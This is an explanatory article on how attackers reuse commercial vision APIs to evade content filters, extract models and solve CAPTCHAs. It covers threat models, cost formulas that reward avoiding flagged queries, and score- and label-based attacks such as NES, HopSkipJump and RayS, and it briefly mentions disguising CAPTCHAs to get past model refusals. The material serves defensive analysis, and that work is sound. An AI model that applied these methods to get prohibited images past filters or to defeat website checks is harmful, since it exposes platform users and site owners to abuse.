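# Public vision APIs as components of attacks on image classifiers, and how to defend against this reuse

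## What a vision API returns and how an attacker can reuse it

A vision API (application programming interface) lets a program send an image to a service over the internet and receive labels, confidence scores, the positions of objects, or an answer in ordinary text. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and many smaller companies sell these services, which customers use to sort photo collections, read documents and screen uploads for prohibited content. The companies keep the models on their own servers, but anyone with an account can send images and read the answers. Researchers have shown since at least 2013 that those answers are useful in attacks, some on the service itself and some on unrelated websites.

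### From a fixed list of classes to an open-ended answer

Most of these services use an image classifier, a mathematical function from pixels to classes. A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Inception v3, a classifier common in laboratory experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Training adjusts the function's parameters, called weights, until its output mostly matches the labels that people gave to a large set of example images. The function outputs one score for every class on a fixed list. The usual list for ImageNet, the standard research collection, has 1,000 classes. The scores add up to one, so they look like probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's label.

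Commercial services differ from this in nearly every respect. Google Cloud's guide to label detection gives this output for a photograph of a street: Street 0.87, Snapshot 0.85, Town 0.85, Night 0.80, Alley 0.71. The five scores add up to about 4.1, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing classes. They behave more like separate estimates of whether each label applies, so several can be high at once. The list of possible labels is also much longer. Firebase's *Image Labeling*, a page for app developers who use the same Google technology, gives the number as more than 10,000.

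Amazon's service, Rekognition, arranges its labels in a hierarchy. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for the labelling function, a photograph of a tulip might come back as flower, plant and tulip, each with 99.0562 percent confidence. For a car, the service also returns the label's "ancestors", Vehicle and Transportation. It leaves out any label below 55 percent confidence unless the customer sets another threshold, and it can return up to 1,000 labels for one image. For common objects it also returns bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where each object is.

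It can be hard to say when a vision API is wrong, because it can return several true labels for one image. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent Rekognition a picture of a baseball and got back Sports at 91.7 percent, Sphere at 86.7 and Baseball at 78.9. All three labels are true, but a laboratory script that checks only whether the top label is "baseball" would record an error. An image of a handwritten zero came back as Text, Number and Symbol, with no label for zero.

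Some answers are deliberately coarse. In the format documented in Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, labels and objects get numerical scores, but adult or violent content gets one of only five ratings, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google says it does this so that customers get much the same answer after a model upgrade. As a side effect, the ratings give an attacker less information than a score with eight decimal places would.

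The newest services have no list of classes. A multimodal model takes images and text and answers in text, so the customer's question determines the kind of answer. OpenAI says its models can describe images, read visible text and answer questions about objects, shapes and colours. Its guide also lists weaknesses, including approximate counts and trouble with precise positions. Meta offers a similar service that takes images with a written prompt and returns text.

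### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misreads it while a person does not. To make this exact, let *x* be the original image, written as a list of numbers, and let *f*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives it. An attacker looks for a change *d*, one number for each number in the image, such that

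*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the test allows. The formula describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. A targeted attack is harder because the altered image must receive a specific label that the attacker chose. Some papers, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), compare the new label with the true one instead of with *f*(*x*). The two versions differ only for images that the classifier already got wrong.

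The "size" of a change also depends on how it is measured, and two measures are common. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank two changes to an image differently. For example, a grey image might have three pixels with brightness values 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One attacker changes them to 104, 146 and 204. The largest change is 4, so the L∞ norm is 4, and the L2 norm is √(16 + 16 + 16), or about 6.9. Another attacker changes only the middle pixel, from 150 to 156, which makes both norms 6. The first change is smaller by L∞ but larger by L2, so a test that allows an L∞ change of 5 would accept only the first image, while a test that allows an L2 change of 6.5 would accept only the second.

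The gap between a perturbation's L∞ and L2 norms grows with the size of the image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each of the 268,203 values in Inception's input changes by 0.05, roughly 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The L∞ norm is 0.05, but the L2 norm is about 26. An attack success rate therefore means little without the norm and ε the researchers used, and studies that used different norms are hard to compare.

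Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values and can produce a large norm, yet hardly anyone would notice the shift. The norms remain in use because they are easy to compute and limit.

The formula also needs adapting for a commercial API, because *f*(*x*) is a list of labels rather than a single label. To get a prohibited image past a filter, an attacker only has to push the incriminating label's score below the customer's threshold, and doesn't need to make another label score highest.

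### Scores, labels and black-box access

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute its gradient, which shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises a given score, and how fast. This makes *d* fairly easy to find. A vision API gives the attacker only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the gradient, the weights or the training data. Each image sent, together with the answer returned, is one query.

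How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the format of the answer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes several formats. In the textbook version of black-box access, the attacker receives a probability for every class. Google's Vision API returned scores for only a varying number of top labels, and Google published no list of all the labels it could return. Google Photos, an app that tags users' pictures, returned labels without scores.

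An attacker learns more from scores than from labels alone. Suppose a small change to an image moves "dog" from 0.71 to 0.73. The label stays the same, but the attacker learns from the score that the change helped. With labels alone, the attacker would learn nothing from this query, because the label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between one label and another. Researchers call a search that uses the scores a score-based attack, and one that uses only the label a decision-based attack. Hiding the scores slows the search but doesn't prevent it. In laboratory tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median attack needed roughly fifty times as many queries once the score of the top label was gone.

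### Oracle, teacher and solver

An attacker can put an API's answers to work in three quite different ways, and the people who suffer are different in each.

**The API as oracle.** An attacker can use the API's answers to guide a search for an image that the API's own classifier mislabels. Ilyas and colleagues did this to Google's Vision API with a photograph of skiers, which the service had correctly given labels such as "skiing". They started from a picture of a dog and changed it in small steps to look like the skiing photograph, using the returned scores to keep "dog" among the labels. The final image looks like the skiers, but the service labelled it Dog with a score of 91 percent, along with a correct label, Snow, at 84 percent. The allowed L∞ change was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the limit in the team's laboratory tests.

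Labelling a skier as a dog harms nobody, but the same kind of search could target a content filter. Another company, Clarifai, sold a classifier that returned the probability that an image was unsafe for work. An attack on such a filter would first harm the API's customers, such as a forum that relies on the filter and ends up publishing images it meant to block. The API's owner would lose some trust, but it would also collect fees for the attacker's queries.

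**Model extraction.** An attacker can also train a model on the API's answers until it behaves like the original. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) named this model extraction in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They had trained the original themselves, in their own account. It was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, in which each confidence value gives an equation that the attacker can solve for the weights. A large neural network behind a commercial vision API has far more weights, so there is no reason to expect 650 queries to reproduce one exactly.

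Copying a model harms the API's owner, who paid for the training and now loses query fees. Tramèr and colleagues add that it can also harm the people whose data went into the training, since a copy can leak information about them. Customers may be harmed later, because an attacker can use even a rough copy as a surrogate model, preparing adversarial examples on it in private and then sending them to the real service.

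**The API as solver.** The attacker uses the API to do the visual work in an attack on someone other than the API's owner. The standard case is solving a CAPTCHA, a website test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as "select every picture that contains a traffic light". *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who pass the picture and the instruction to a multimodal model, often through a commercial API, and submit the model's answer to the website. The victim in its threat model is the protected website, which may have no contract with the API's owner and no way of knowing which API the attacker used.

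A classifier that resists small changes helps defend against the oracle role, in which the attacker succeeds when the classifier is wrong. It does not defend against the solver role, because the attacker has no *d* to find and wants *f*(*x*) to be correct. A more robust classifier might even help a solver, because CAPTCHA designers have long relied on noise and distortion to confuse programs. In the oracle role, an attacker also typically sends long series of nearly identical images, which an owner can look for, whereas a solver sends ordinary pictures and asks a sensible question about each.

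The owner's remaining option is to refuse the work. According to its guide, OpenAI's system blocks the submission of CAPTCHAs for safety reasons. This may give websites only limited protection, since Wang and colleagues also consider attackers who run an open model on their own machines, where no company can refuse the work.

### Where the idea came from

People sold ways to get past CAPTCHAs before vision APIs were any good. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues described the market in 2010, when sellers offered both automated solvers and human workers who typed in the answers in real time. Website designers turned to pictures partly because recognising what a photograph shows seemed harder for software than reading distorted letters.

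Companies were meanwhile solving image recognition problems for other reasons and putting the results online. *Web Services Based Attacks against Image CAPTCHAs* (Lorenzi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2013) considers three such services: reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture on the web; similarity search, which finds pictures that look alike; and automatic annotation, which attaches words to a picture. Combined with keyword matching and some statistics, these services let an attacker avoid the recognition problem on which the CAPTCHA's security rested.

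In 2016, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis applied the idea in *I Am Robot* to Google's reCAPTCHA, then the most widely used CAPTCHA. It showed users a sample picture and asked them to pick similar ones from nine candidates. The researchers sent the pictures to public annotation services, including Clarifai and Alchemy, and to Google's own reverse image search. For a photograph of wine, Alchemy returned "wine" and "glass", while Clarifai returned a list of tags from "drink" to "cabernet". Other tools added "punching bag". The system selected a picture when one of its tags matched reCAPTCHA's hint, such as "wine". Because some tags did not match the hint exactly, the team also trained a small program to judge which tags belonged with which hint. The full system solved about seven in ten challenges, and Google changed reCAPTCHA after the researchers reported their findings.

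Matching tags to hints is now largely unnecessary because a multimodal model processes the instruction and the picture together. However, Wang and colleagues found that the models of late 2025 handled recognition well but struggled with exact positions and multi-step spatial reasoning. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents it evaluated still have major difficulty with exact counting, continuous geometry and steps in a fixed order, since one missed object or wrong count can lead to a wrong final click.

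## Setting the threat model and counting an attack's cost

A threat model is a written statement of what an operator wants to protect, who might attack it, and what that attacker can see, do and afford. Without one, a test result such as "the attack worked on 60 percent of images" is hard to act on, because it doesn't show whether a real attacker could afford the attack. The owner of a vision API, a forum that filters uploads with it, and a website whose CAPTCHA someone solves with the API each need their own threat model.

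### Writing it down

The table gives a threat model for each of two invented services. The forum worries that someone will use its filter as an oracle, and the labelling company worries that someone will copy its model.

| Entry | Forum that filters uploads | Company that sells image labels |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Readers, who should not see prohibited images | The trained model and the fees it earns |
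| What the service reveals | Whether the post appears | Several labels, each with a score |
| Attacker's goal | Publish a prohibited image that people can still recognise | Train a copy that usually gives the same labels |
| Budget | Perhaps $50 per image | Less than the cost of training a model from scratch |
| Accounts | Dozens, because sign-up is free | One paid account |
| After a flagged query | The forum blocks the post and suspends the account after several flags | Nothing: the customer gets the answer they paid for |

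The second row is easy to fill in wrongly, so an operator should base it on the responses the service actually sends, not on its documentation. The forum has no public API, but it still answers queries, because a post either appears or doesn't. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes this indirect route in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, under *AI-Enabled Product or Service*. The entry says such access may also reveal details of the model in logs or metadata. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers outputs, such as class scores, that the system doesn't need to function and that its designers never meant users to see.

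The goal has to be specific enough for a tester to tell whether an attack reached it. For the forum, that means specifying the norm and the largest change allowed, or having people judge whether the altered image still shows what it showed before. It also means stating whether the attacker needs to get one particular image through or any one of a thousand, which is much easier.

The table leaves out what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish black-box attackers from white-box attackers, who know the model and its training data in full, with "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its weights. Hardly any outsider has white-box knowledge of a commercial API, but testers assume attackers have it, including knowledge of the defences, to test the system's worst case. It seems prudent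 for an operator to assume at least that the attacker knows which defences exist, since a determined customer can often work that out from the service's behaviour.

### Where the three roles fit in the NIST and MITRE catalogues

Standard names let an operator compare its threat model with other people's. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the latest final edition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to violate and what access they need. Using an API as an oracle is an integrity violation, under "black-box evasion" (NISTAML.025). Copying the model is a privacy compromise, under "model extraction" (NISTAML.031), since the field uses "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as secrets about people. Both attacks need only what NIST calls query access.

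The solver role fits the taxonomy badly. The nearest heading is "misuse violations" (NISTAML.04), and the only attack indexed under it is prompt injection, which uses crafted input to make a model act against its developer's instructions. That could cover an attacker who disguises a CAPTCHA so that a model answers it when it would normally refuse, but it doesn't obviously cover one who sends the CAPTCHA to a service that has no rule against it, because that attacker hasn't circumvented anything. The heading also appears only in the generative AI half of the taxonomy, so it excludes the image-tagging services that Sivakorn and colleagues used against reCAPTCHA in 2016.

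NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems (models that act through software tools) and adds a separate index of attacks on them. Until NIST finishes the draft, the 2025 identifiers are safer to cite.

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the release of May 2026. MITRE (2026) now updates ATLAS every month, so a threat model should record which release it used.

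For an API owner, the central ATLAS entry is MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* (AML.T0040). It describes legitimate API access as a source of information about the model, a way to craft and check adversarial inputs, and a way to deliver them. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* (AML.T0024.002) covers copying and lists avoiding the per-query fee as one motive. The solver role also fits ATLAS poorly, because ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems and the CAPTCHA solver's victim may not run one. The closest tactic is probably Resource Development, in which attackers build or acquire capabilities for later use.

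### What a query costs

Most research on decision-based attacks measures cost by the total number of queries. That is reasonable if every query costs the attacker the same, but on a content filter it doesn't. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed this formula instead:

cost = Q_total × c0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of all queries, and c0 is the base cost of each one, such as a fee or the time spent waiting under a rate limit. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag, so a flagged query costs c0 + c_flagged.

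Whether a query counts as flagged depends only on the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is flagged, while an altered pornographic image that gets through is not. An operator who counts flags in the logs therefore counts the attacker's failures and some innocent users' queries, but misses the attacker's successes.

The values of c0 and c_flagged are nearly opposite for a paid labelling API and a social media site's content filter. The API charges for every image, so c0 is small but positive. Some of its customers are forums that routinely send it prohibited images to find out which ones to remove, so a flag is a normal result and c_flagged is close to zero. On the social media site, uploading is free, so c0 is close to zero, but a user can lose their account after several flags, so c_flagged is high.

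The attacks most common in research were not designed to limit flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the image its original class. Across these attacks, 50 to 84 percent of queries were flagged. RayS, which searches along one direction at a time, and HopSkipJump, which estimates which way the class boundary slopes, both limited the L∞ norm of the change to the image. To reduce the median change to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, RayS needed a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged, and HopSkipJump needed 3,591, of which 1,789 were flagged.

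We can convert these counts into money by assuming an API fee of $1 per thousand images and, separately, a penalty of $1 per flag.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Fee only | Fee and $1 per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $244.33 |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | $3.59 | $1,792.59 |

Counting only the fee, either attack costs less than a cup of coffee per image. With the penalty included, the fee is about a tenth of one percent of the RayS bill, so a filter operator who multiplied the fee by ten would barely change the total. HopSkipJump costs eleven times as much as RayS without the penalty but about seven times as much with it, because a larger share of RayS's queries are flagged.

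The $1 penalty is invented, but an operator can estimate a realistic one by dividing the price of a replacement account by the number of flags an account lasts for. An account that costs $7 and lasts for seven flags gives a penalty of $1 per flag. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the published rules of Facebook and X that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They called this an educated guess because platforms disclose little about how their filters work.

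If a platform buys its classifier from a vendor, an attacker may be able to buy access to the same one, run the whole search from a paid account where flags carry no penalty, and upload only the finished image. MITRE notes more generally that systems built on the same model share its weaknesses. The platform might use a different threshold or process images before classifying them, which would make the attack harder. Still, when the classifier is for sale, the low price in the "fee only" column may be the relevant one, however strict the platform's penalties are.

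### Attacks that try not to set off flags

An attacker who is penalized for flagged queries can look for a search that causes fewer of them. Many decision-based attacks repeatedly search for the point where the label changes between a prohibited image and a version altered so heavily that the classifier lets it through. Suppose there are 1,000 positions between the two images. A binary search halves the range with each query, so it needs about ten queries, and around half of them are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced it with a line search, which starts at the altered image and moves one step at a time towards the original. It can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged.

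They compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where a flag is a broken egg. A second egg allows large steps until the first egg breaks, then small steps within the last gap. For 1,000 positions, this takes at most about 63 queries and two flags. An attacker can choose the balance between queries and flags according to how damaging a flag is.

For RayS, trading more queries for fewer flagged ones lowers the attack's cost. The modified version reached the same 8-step change on ImageNet with about 103 flagged queries instead of 244. It also made 3.4 times as many queries, though the paper applies this figure to non-flagged queries in one place and to the total in another. The first reading implies about 390 queries altogether, and the second about 1,120. At the prices assumed above, the attack costs between $103 and $105 on either reading, against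 $244 for the original. Even on the second reading, the modified version is cheaper once a flagged query costs about six times as much as an ordinary one. Another version, which took large and then small steps and stopped each search early when it had gained enough, reduced flagged queries by only a factor of 1.8 but also reduced non-flagged ones by 8 percent.

The modified version of RayS also had fewer queries flagged than the original on a commercial detector of adult images, though the reduction was smaller in absolute terms. The researchers tested 200 pictures and allowed a median change of 32 steps, which is four times as large as in the laboratory and noticeable to a person. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The detector's owner charged the same for every query, so flagged queries carried no penalty in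 this test. The researchers estimate that on a platform that restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta's rules did at the time, an attacker would have needed 12 accounts with the modified version instead of 25 with the original.

Flagged queries are harder to avoid in attacks that limit the L2 norm. The most successful modification cut HopSkipJump's flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but raised its total queries by a factor of roughly 350 to 1,400. On ImageNet, the original attack used 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged, which would cost about $955 at the assumed prices. The stealthier version would avoid about 340 of those flags but add more than a million ordinary queries, raising the cost to at least $1,700.

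Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that X allows 2,400 posts a day per account, so a million harmless posts would use up around 400 accounts if the attacker switched accounts at each daily limit. A hundred flagged posts would use up only about ten. Counting only flagged queries, as the earlier design did, can therefore lead an attacker to choose a worse plan.

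Their version of the formula sets the cost of an ordinary query at 1 and the cost of a flagged one at *c*\*, which can take any value from 1 upwards:

total cost = N_flagged × *c*\* + N_other

Debenedetti and colleagues define *c*\* as 1 + c_flagged/c0, where c_flagged is the penalty for a flagged query and c0 is the fee per query. With a $1 penalty and a fee of a tenth of a cent, *c*\* is 1,001. Their search divides the remaining range in the ratio 1 to *c*\* instead of in half, so the more a flag costs, the closer the next query stays to the harmless end. This is binary search when *c*\* is 1, and it approaches the line search as *c*\* grows without limit. At a *c*\* of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

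Salmani and colleagues also changed how attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate the slope of the boundary. The usual method tries random changes around a point on the boundary, and about half of them set off a flag. Their method moves the point a little way into the harmless region, so fewer changes set off a flag, and gives more weight to those that do. Across the cost ratios they tested on standard image benchmarks, the combined method lowered costs by up to 40 percent in some settings. A defender therefore can't assign an attack a single fixed cost. An operator who changes its penalties also changes which attack costs least, and should recalculate with the new values.

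The formula doesn't count the attacker's time or skill, or the value of an image that gets through. It also assigns almost no cost to a transfer attack, which an attacker prepares on a surrogate model and sends to the target only at the end. Debenedetti and colleagues note that these attacks succeed less often, and that an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers still has to send the target some images that it flags.

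### What real attackers do

Documented attackers mostly don't seem to search for tiny changes to an image's pixels. Vassilev and colleagues collected examples from outside the laboratory, including two that involved no such search. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face verification that US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a man in New Jersey had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

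The closest case to a vision API is a commercial phishing detector that examined images of web pages for signs of fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study Vassilev and colleagues summarise, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images without using optimisation.

This is decent evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that optimisation is rare. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The ID.me figure has a similar problem, because it counts only the attempts the company noticed.

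The records also include more elaborate attacks, but security researchers carried out most of them. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to test them, targeted an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. As CyberDefenders describe it, the team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Outside researchers similarly evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training a model to imitate it. Vassilev and colleagues say that the malware and email demonstrations they list did not lead to attacks in the wild.

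The cost formula gives one reason criminals would choose simple edits such as cropping. If someone tries five crops of a prohibited image on a filter with a $1 penalty and the fifth gets through, they have paid about $4 and done no programming. RayS would have cost $244, or $103 for the version that avoids flags. An operator who has never tested the filter with crops, blurs and stickers should probably do that before paying anyone to run HopSkipJump.

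However, optimisation keeps getting cheaper. The first decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, which would cost over $100 per image at the assumed fee. Later attacks cut the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and Vassilev and colleagues now say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Published working code also reduces the skill required. If operators also get better at catching crops and blurs, attackers will have more reason to choose optimisation over these simple edits.

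How much this matters depends on which term of the formula dominates. On a filter that penalizes flagged queries, the attacker's cost falls only as fast as the number of those queries, and $103 for one image is still a lot for a spammer. On a paid API with no penalty, RayS already costs about 33 cents per image in laboratory conditions, so price can't be what deters attackers there.

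## Measuring attacks that query the classifier repeatedly

Ilyas and colleagues turned a picture of a dog into one of skiers by using each answer from Google's API to choose the next small change. In other attacks of this kind, the attacker also sends an image, reads the answer, changes the image and sends it again. The attacks differ in how much of the answer the attacker uses and how the attacker picks the next image. An attack can take twenty queries or a million, depending on those choices and on how small the final change has to be.

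### Estimating a gradient from scores

An outsider can't compute a classifier's gradient but can measure it. If *F* is the score for some label and *x* is a single number, the attacker raises *x* by a small amount *h*, lowers it by *h*, and divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs:

slope ≈ [*F*(*x* + *h*) − *F*(*x* − *h*)] / 2*h*

This is a finite difference. It takes two queries for each number in the input. Inception v3's input has 268,203 numbers, so measuring the slope for all of them takes 536,406 queries, which is enough for only one step of the attack.

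Ilyas and colleagues got around this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. They changed every pixel at once, in a random direction *u* whose entries come from a bell curve. To see why this works, replace *F* with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

*J*(*x*) = E[*F*(*x* + σ*u*)]

E stands for the average over all random directions, and σ (sigma) sets how strong the noise is. Now write θ for the noisy image *x* + σ*u*, and π(θ|*x*) for how likely each noisy image is. The average becomes an integral, ∫ *F*(θ) π(θ|*x*) dθ, in which only π depends on *x*. For a bell curve, the gradient of π is π × (θ − *x*)/σ², which equals π × *u*/σ. So

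∇*J*(*x*) = (1/σ) E[*F*(*x* + σ*u*) *u*].

The right-hand side contains only scores, which the attacker can get from the API. In practice the attacker draws *n* directions and uses each one both forwards and backwards, which makes the estimate less noisy:

∇*F*(*x*) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ { [*F*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *F*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)] / 2σ } × *u*ᵢ

The part in curly brackets is the finite difference again, measured along *u*ᵢ instead of along one pixel.

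A toy classifier takes images with two pixels, *a* and *b*, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Its score for "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 5*a* − 2*b* − 0.5, and it labels an image "cat" when that score is above 0.5. The attacker, who doesn't know the formula, starts from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, which scores 0.731, and draws two directions, with σ = 0.1.

| Direction *u* | Score at *x* + 0.1*u* | Score at *x* − 0.1*u* | Slope along *u* | Slope × *u* |
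|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.802 | 0.646 | 0.783 | (0.783, 0.391) |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.634 | 0.810 | −0.879 | (0.440, −0.879) |

The average of the last column is (0.611, −0.244). The true gradient, calculated from the formula, is (0.983, −0.393). The estimate is too short but points in almost exactly the right direction. Its length doesn't matter here because Ilyas and colleagues used only the signs. To lower the "cat" score, the attacker darkens *a* and brightens *b*. One step of 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.6), which scores 0.574. After another four queries and a second step, the image is (0.3, 0.7) and scores 0.401, so the label is no longer "cat". The L∞ norm of the change is 0.2.

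The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because two directions at right angles cover every possible change to a two-pixel image. For an image with 268,203 numbers, a few dozen random directions capture only a small part of the gradient. Each step is then only a little better than a random one, and the attack takes a hundred steps or more. In laboratory tests against Inception v3, with every score visible and an L∞ limit of 0.05, it still made the classifier give 99.2 percent of 1,000 images a randomly chosen wrong label. The median was 11,550 queries, about 2 percent of what the pixel-by-pixel method needs for a single step.

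An attacker can also use scores without estimating a gradient. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, recolours a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the new colours if they shrink the gap between the original label's score and the next-highest score. Otherwise it discards them and tries another square.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

When a classifier returns labels without scores, most small changes to the image don't change its output. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the label they wanted. The attack succeeded on 90 percent of 100 images, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries.

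It is much cheaper to measure a distance. For an image *x* and a direction *v*, define

*g*(*v*) = the smallest *r* > 0 for which *f*(*x* + *rv*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The value *g*(*v*) is how far the attacker has to push the image along *v* before the label changes. If every entry of *v* is +1 or −1, then *r* is also the L∞ norm of the change. The attacker wants a direction for which *g*(*v*) is small.

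In the toy example, suppose the attacker starts with *v* = (−1, −1), which darkens both pixels equally, and uses binary search to find the distance at which the label changes. At a distance of 0.5 the label is no longer "cat". At 0.25 it is "cat" again, at 0.375 it isn't, and at 0.3125 it is. The search converges to *g*(*v*) = 1/3. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so about eight queries determine the distance as precisely as the file format allows.

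Binary search only measures *g*(*v*), so the attacker has to change the direction to make it smaller. Suppose they flip the sign for the second pixel, making *v* (−1, +1), and send one query at the old distance of 1/3. The label there is not "cat", so the new direction must reach the boundary at a distance of 1/3 or less. A second binary search, this time between 0 and 1/3, finds it at 1/7, or about 0.143. If the label had been "cat", the attacker would have dropped the new direction after that one query. The best distance found therefore never gets worse, but it can stop improving if no single flip helps. If a line crosses the boundary several times, binary search may find one of the farther crossings instead of the nearest.

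The attack in *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the binary searches by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find the distance to the decision boundary in either direction.

### Four attacks compared

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only search for ImageNet-scale classifiers. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as random noise, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Later attacks, HopSkipJump and RayS, use queries more efficiently. The last column of the table gives the median query counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on ResNet-50.

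| Attack | Information it uses | How it produces the next image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores of the original label and its closest rival | Recolours a random square and keeps the change if the gap between the two scores shrinks | Not in this test |
| Boundary Attack | Whether one image has a wrong label | Takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label stays wrong | 4,555 (L2 of 10) |
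| HopSkipJump | Whether each of many small changes around one boundary point gives a wrong label | Estimates which way the boundary slopes, steps away from it, then returns to it by binary search | 1,752 (L2 of 10); 3,591 (L∞ of 8 steps) |
| RayS | Whether a new direction gives a wrong label at the current best distance | Flips the signs in one block of pixels, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones | 328 (L∞ of 8 steps) |

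A perturbation with an L2 norm of 10, spread evenly over ResNet-50's input, changes each pixel's color values by about 7 on a 255-point scale, so the two limits are roughly similar in size.

HopSkipJump's slope estimate is close to the NES formula, except that it uses +1 or −1 instead of the difference between two scores. A yes or no carries less information than a score, so the attack needs many queries, and over 90 percent of them go into these estimates. RayS doesn't estimate a slope. It gets results quickly by considering only directions made of +1 and −1, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that it fails to reach very small changes to the image, and that HopSkipJump eventually finds smaller ones.

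Query counts depend heavily on when the attack stops. The literature gives three very different counts for Boundary Attack. Its median was 4,555 queries at the L2 limit in the table. Debenedetti and colleagues say it takes more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Brendel and colleagues ran it on 20 images until it stopped improving, which took an average of 1.2 million queries. The typical change to a pixel value was then around 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a tenth of one brightness step and too small for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker who only wants to get past a filter would stop far earlier.

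### Commercial targets from 2017 onwards

Brendel and colleagues also tried Boundary Attack on two models sold by Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack. They show five successful examples for each model. Most of the changes were much larger than in laboratory tests, typically 8 to 25 brightness steps by their figures, and the noise was slightly noticeable in some pictures.

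The Google attack by Ilyas and colleagues faced a different restriction, because the labels Google returned for the skiing photograph didn't include "dog" and the attacker therefore had no "dog" score to raise. The attack started instead from an image of a real dog, which put "dog" on the list of returned labels. It then alternated between tightening the limit on how far the image could differ from the skiing photograph and raising the "dog" score again within the new limit. If "dog" dropped off the list, the attack went back and took a smaller step.

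In the laboratory version of this attack, Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top label and its score. The attack succeeded on 93.6 percent of images with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when they could see all the scores. They don't say how many queries the skiing picture took. The demonstration shows that a targeted attack on Google's service was possible, but one picture isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

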